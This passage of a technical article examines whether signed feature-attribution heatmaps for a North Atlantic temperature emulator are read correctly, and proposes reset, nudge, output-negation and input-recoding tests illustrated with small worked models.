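Xu and colleagues worried that negative temperatures could lead readers to "contradictory conclusions", so they ran preliminary experiments on all four sign combinations of input and heatmap value. They give the result in one sentence, without data or a description of the experiments, and promise follow-up studies to verify it.

It is unclear whether they published a follow-up. The same six authors continued the work in *A Bayesian Deep Learning Approach to Near-Term Climate Prediction* (Luo, Nadiga and colleagues, 2022), but they studied the accuracy and uncertainty of the forecasts. Several of them returned to heatmaps in *Extending Two Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Deep Climate Emulators* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues), which applies feature attribution to a network that reconstructs climate fields from sparse measurements. Its abstract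 doesn't mention the sign check.

For the sum of the scores, no experiment was necessary. Let P be the sum of the positive scores on a heatmap and −N the sum of the negative ones. Completeness then requires

P − N = f(x) − f(0)

Together, the positive scores raise the output above its baseline level and the negative scores lower it. This holds for any network and input, so only numerical errors could have made an experiment show otherwise. It applies to Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap, but not to Guided Backprop, which lacks completeness.

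Completeness does not guarantee that any single cell's score has the correct sign. In the two-cell model f = 2a − 3b with both cells one degree warm, the correct scores are +2 and −3. Scores of −3 and +2 also add up to the output of −1, but both signs are wrong. A useful experiment therefore has to test individual cells or patches.

The check also has to separate a cell's contribution from its slope. The claim that positive areas "increase" the output is true of their contributions, but further warming in those areas would not necessarily increase it.

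### What did zero mean?

Xu and colleagues do not say what temperature zero stands for in their inputs, although both the sign of each input and the baseline depend on it. Zero was probably each location's long-term average, which Luo and colleagues subtracted before scaling their data to unit variance. They used the same simulation, input size and number of training samples as the earlier study. If Xu and colleagues also subtracted the average, a negative cell was colder than normal for its location.

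If the researchers had subtracted one average for the entire basin, values off Greenland would nearly always be negative and subtropical values nearly always positive. The check across the four sign combinations would then have compared cold regions with warm regions instead of cold years with warm years.

### Three methods that had to agree

For a location on the coast of Greenland, Xu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap gave almost identical heatmaps. This looks like confirmation from three methods, but two of them were the same calculation. With K baselines, the DeepLiftShap score is

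Aᵢ = (1/K) · Σₖ (DeepLIFT score of input i against baseline k)

If every baseline is a map of zeros, all K terms are equal and their average is the ordinary DeepLIFT score.

Integrated Gradients is a separate calculation, but it used the same baseline, so its scores had to add up to the same total. It also gives the same scores as DeepLIFT for a linear model, and a network that mostly copies recent temperatures may be close to linear.

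The three heatmaps also followed the coastline closely, while Guided Backprop highlighted a larger area. The researchers attribute the difference to gradient shattering, but there may be a simpler explanation. If the land cells contained zeros, the other three methods would have left them blank, because they give a score of zero to any input equal to its baseline. Guided Backprop does not multiply by the input, so it can highlight land. In that case, the coastline came from the formulas and is not evidence of what the network had learned.

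### The ablation tested distance

Xu and colleagues also ran an ablation experiment, removing a small region from the input and comparing the predictions before and after. The prediction changed around the region's boundary and hardly at all farther away. This supports their finding that the network relies on nearby water. The experiment also exposed a weakness in the network, because climate scientists expect distant regions to have some influence. Luo and colleagues later described a version of the network with an extra layer that connects distant locations.

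The experiment did not test the signs, though it easily could have. The researchers could have compared the signed change at any one output cell with the sum of that cell's DeepLIFT scores over the removed region. If the scores added up to +0.4, resetting the region to the baseline should have lowered the prediction by about 0.4, at least in a nearly linear network.

### A check with eight cases

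The four combinations leave out the sign of the output. They can distinguish the contribution reading from the sensitivity reading, but not from the support reading, because those two differ only when the output is negative. Including the output's sign gives eight cases. A fuller check could go as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as the predicted temperature at one cell, and record the baseline map and the output it produces.
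2. Compute heatmaps for many test maps. Sort the input cells by three signs: whether the input is above or below its baseline, whether the attribution is positive or negative, and whether the output is above or below its baseline level.
3. Draw the same number of cells from each case, leaving out cells whose scores are close to zero.
4. Reset one cell to its baseline value, rerun the network and record the change in the output.
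5. Restore the cell, raise it slightly, rerun the network and record the change again.

The table shows the results for f = 2a − 3b with a baseline of zeros. The upward nudge is 0.1 degrees.

| Input | Attribution | Output | Example | Change after reset | Change after nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | cell a in (a = 1, b = −1) | −2 | +0.2 |
| + | + | − | cell a in (1, 1) | −2 | +0.2 |
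| + | − | + | cell b in (2, 1) | +3 | −0.3 |
| + | − | − | cell b in (1, 1) | +3 | −0.3 |
| − | + | + | cell b in (1, −1) | −3 | −0.3 |
| − | + | − | cell b in (−2, −1) | −3 | −0.3 |
| − | − | + | cell a in (−1, −1) | +2 | +0.2 |
| − | − | − | cell a in (−1, 1) | +2 | +0.2 |

Under the contribution reading, resetting a cell with a positive score should lower the output, and resetting one with a negative score should raise it. This happens in all eight rows. Under the sensitivity reading, the nudge should change the output in the direction of the score, which happens only in the four rows where the cell is warm. The support reading fails in the four rows with a negative output. In the second row, for example, a positive score would mean that cell a supports the negative prediction, but resetting a makes the prediction more negative.

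Maps in which a and b are each +1 or −1 cover only six of the eight cases, because b has the larger effect and determines the sign of the output. The other two cases require a to be +2 or −2. With a real emulator, a researcher may have to search many maps to find an example of every case, and some cases may have none.

The results should be reported separately for each sign combination. Suppose that 90% of the influential cells in an emulator have positive slopes. A map that simply colours warm water red and cold water blue would have the right sign at those cells and the wrong sign at every influential cell with a negative slope. It would therefore be right at 90% of the influential cells, even though it contains no information about the network.

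A mismatch between the reset and the attribution can come from an interaction between cells rather than an error in the attribution, as with the two warm cells whose effects interfered. Resetting both cells together lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, a drop that matches the sum of their Integrated Gradients scores. So when a single cell fails the check, resetting it with its neighbours can show whether an interaction is responsible.

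Patches also reduce the number of runs needed. Resetting every input value of the North Atlantic emulator separately would take 315,000 runs for each test map. Resetting patches of 5 by 5 cells, each in all 36 months at once, takes only 350, plus another 350 for the nudges. *Using feature importance as an exploratory data analysis tool* (Ries, Goode and colleagues, 2025) applies a method of this general kind, "spatiotemporal zeroed feature importance", to study how associations between climate variables change over space and time.

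### Negating the output

Two further tests alter the network without changing what it has learned. The first multiplies the weights and bias of the output layer by −1, so the network returns −f. An input that raised f by 2 now lowers −f by 2, so every contribution score should change sign and keep its size. Support scores should stay the same.

The table applies this test to f = 2 · ReLU(a) − 3 · ReLU(b) with both cells at +1.

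| Method | Scores for f (output −1) | Scores for −f (output +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | a: +2, b: −3 | a: −2, b: +3 |
| Integrated Gradients divided by the output | a: −2, b: +3 | a: −2, b: +3 |
| LRP with alpha-1-beta-0 | a: −1, b: 0 | a: 0, b: +1 |

Integrated Gradients passes the check. Dividing its scores by the output turns them into support scores, which stay the same when the network is negated, as expected. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule fails because its scores neither change sign nor stay the same. It keeps only the positive contributions to each neuron, which come from a in the original network and from b in the negated one, so the score moves from one cell to the other. The total still changes from −1 to +1, so a researcher who compared only the totals would miss the failure.

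Guided Backprop, one of the four methods in the emulator study, can also fail. When a pair of ReLUs represents −3b and b is cold, Guided Backprop gives the correct slope of −3. After negation, the slope should be +3. But the signal that reaches the active ReLU is now negative, so Guided Backprop deletes it and gives a score of zero.

Mamalakis and colleagues similarly recommend explaining a classifier's rejected categories as well as the chosen one. A network that predicts a temperature has no rejected category, but a researcher can always negate its output.

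### Recoding an input

The second test changes how the data records one input. Instead of the temperature anomaly b, the network receives the "coldness" u = −b, and the researcher reverses the signs of the first-layer weights attached to that input. The predictions stay the same. The two-cell model becomes

f = 2a + 3u

If b is −1, then u is +1, and the cell's contribution is +3 both before the change (−3 × (−1)) and after it (3 × 1). A contribution should not depend on whether the data records warmth or coldness, or on whether a modeller counts eastward or westward wind as positive.

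For Integrated Gradients, the score stays the same in any network. The distance from the baseline and the average slope both change sign, so their product is unaffected. The baseline value must also change sign, which makes no difference if it is zero.

A gradient heatmap does change, from −3 to +3, as a slope should, because raising the coldness means lowering the temperature. The test therefore shows whether a heatmap contains slopes or contributions, which helps when a figure's caption is vague.

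Some LRP rules fail this test. In the neuron ReLU(−3p + 2q) with p = q = −1, the z-plus rule gives the whole score to q because only q has a positive weight. If the researcher records both inputs as coldness, with u = −p and v = −q, the neuron becomes ReLU(3u − 2v) and the rule gives the whole score to u. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives the whole score to the first input (p or u) in both versions, so it passes this test, although it fails the first test.

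Passing both tests does not prove that the signs are right. The w-squared rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which do not change when a weight changes sign. If the layers above use the z rule, this rule passes both tests, because negating the output reverses every score and recoding an input does not change them. But it gives q a score of +0.31, even though cold at q lowered the neuron's value. Resetting q to zero raises that value from 1 to 3, which reveals an error that neither symmetry test detects.

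### When the surroundings decide the sign

A check can also go wrong by testing each cell in only one kind of map. Consider a network that multiplies two inputs:

f = ab

Products like this arise when an ocean current carries heat, because the amount of heat depends on the speed of the current times a difference in temperature. Let both inputs be −1 and the baseline be zero. On the straight path from the baseline, b goes from 0 to −1. The slope with respect to a equals b, so its average is −0.5, and the Integrated Gradients score for a is

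(−1 − 0) × (−0.5) = +0.5

If b is +1 instead and a is still −1, the average slope is +0.5 and the score for a is −0.5.

| a | b | Output | Attribution of a | Change after resetting a | Change after raising a by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.1 |

The resets have the same signs as the attributions in every row. They are twice as large because a and b produce the output jointly, so removing either one removes the entire output.

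If a researcher tested only maps in which a and b had the same sign, the attribution of a would always be positive. The researcher might conclude that any departure from normal at a raises the output, which is wrong whenever b has the opposite sign. Collecting maps in which a cell has roughly the same value but its surroundings differ can help avoid this mistake. In a linear model, the cell's attribution would have the same sign in all of them. If the sign varies, the cell's effect depends on conditions elsewhere, so a single map cannot show whether cold water at that cell generally raises or lowers the output.

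### Correlated cells and unrealistic maps

Maps with unusual surroundings are scarce because nearby temperatures vary together. If two cells have a correlation of 0.9 and their anomalies follow a joint normal distribution, they have opposite signs in only about 14% of maps. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (Nadiga, 2021) analysed the same North Atlantic simulation as the emulator study, with the same 12-month average. Four spatial patterns accounted for about half of the variation in temperature, and 30 for about 95%, although each map in the emulator study has 8,750 cells.

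The maps are also similar from one month to the next. Nadiga found that temperatures in the northern part of the basin may be predictable for up to about eight years. The simulation contains only 100 separate periods of that length. A check on hundreds of consecutive maps could therefore test the same few situations many times, so the test maps should be years apart.

Correlation also makes the resets less trustworthy, because resetting one cell in a warm patch is as unrealistic as warming one cell alone. Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing "super-features", groups of variables or neighbouring locations that change together in nature. They also describe a study of monsoon storms that dropped variables until no remaining pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This can work with a list of separate predictors, but on an ocean map it would remove most of the cells.

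In the North Atlantic emulator, the moving average creates the same problem across time. Suppose a researcher raises a cell by 0.5 °C in the latest input map and leaves the other 35 maps unchanged. If each map averages the 12 months up to its date, the latest month would have to be 6 °C warmer to produce that change. A more realistic test would make one month 1.2 °C warmer, which raises up to 12 consecutive maps by 0.1 °C each.

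The choice can reverse the result. A network that extends the latest trend might compute

f = 2x₁ − x₂

where x₁ is the temperature at a cell in the latest map and x₂ is the temperature there one month earlier. With both at +1, the contributions are +2 and −1. Raising x₂ alone by 0.1 lowers the forecast by 0.1, which confirms that its slope is negative. But raising both by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.1. The earlier month is blue on its heatmap even though lasting warmth at that cell makes the forecast warmer. Adding up the scores for both months gives +1, the correct contribution of the lasting warmth.

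A researcher can also test whole patterns, like those Nadiga found. A map is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by an amplitude, and a researcher can reset or nudge an amplitude just like the value of a cell. Integrated Gradients can score the amplitudes too. The sign of a pattern is arbitrary, because reversing both the pattern and its amplitude gives the same map. This reversal only recodes the input, so the score does not change.

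Patterns can even remove an interaction. For f = ab, let m = (a + b)/2 be the average of the two cells and d = (a − b)/2 half their difference. Then

f = m² − d²

When a = b = −1, m is −1 and d is 0, so m gets a score of +1. When a = −1 and b = +1, m is 0 and d is −1, so d gets a score of −1. Resetting m in the first map or d in the second changes the output by exactly the size of the score. The sign of each score no longer depends on the surroundings, because shared warmth or cold raises the output and a contrast between the cells lowers it.

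Patterns that span the whole basin would suit the North Atlantic emulator poorly, because it uses only the water near the target cell. A researcher could instead compute the patterns from that neighbourhood alone.
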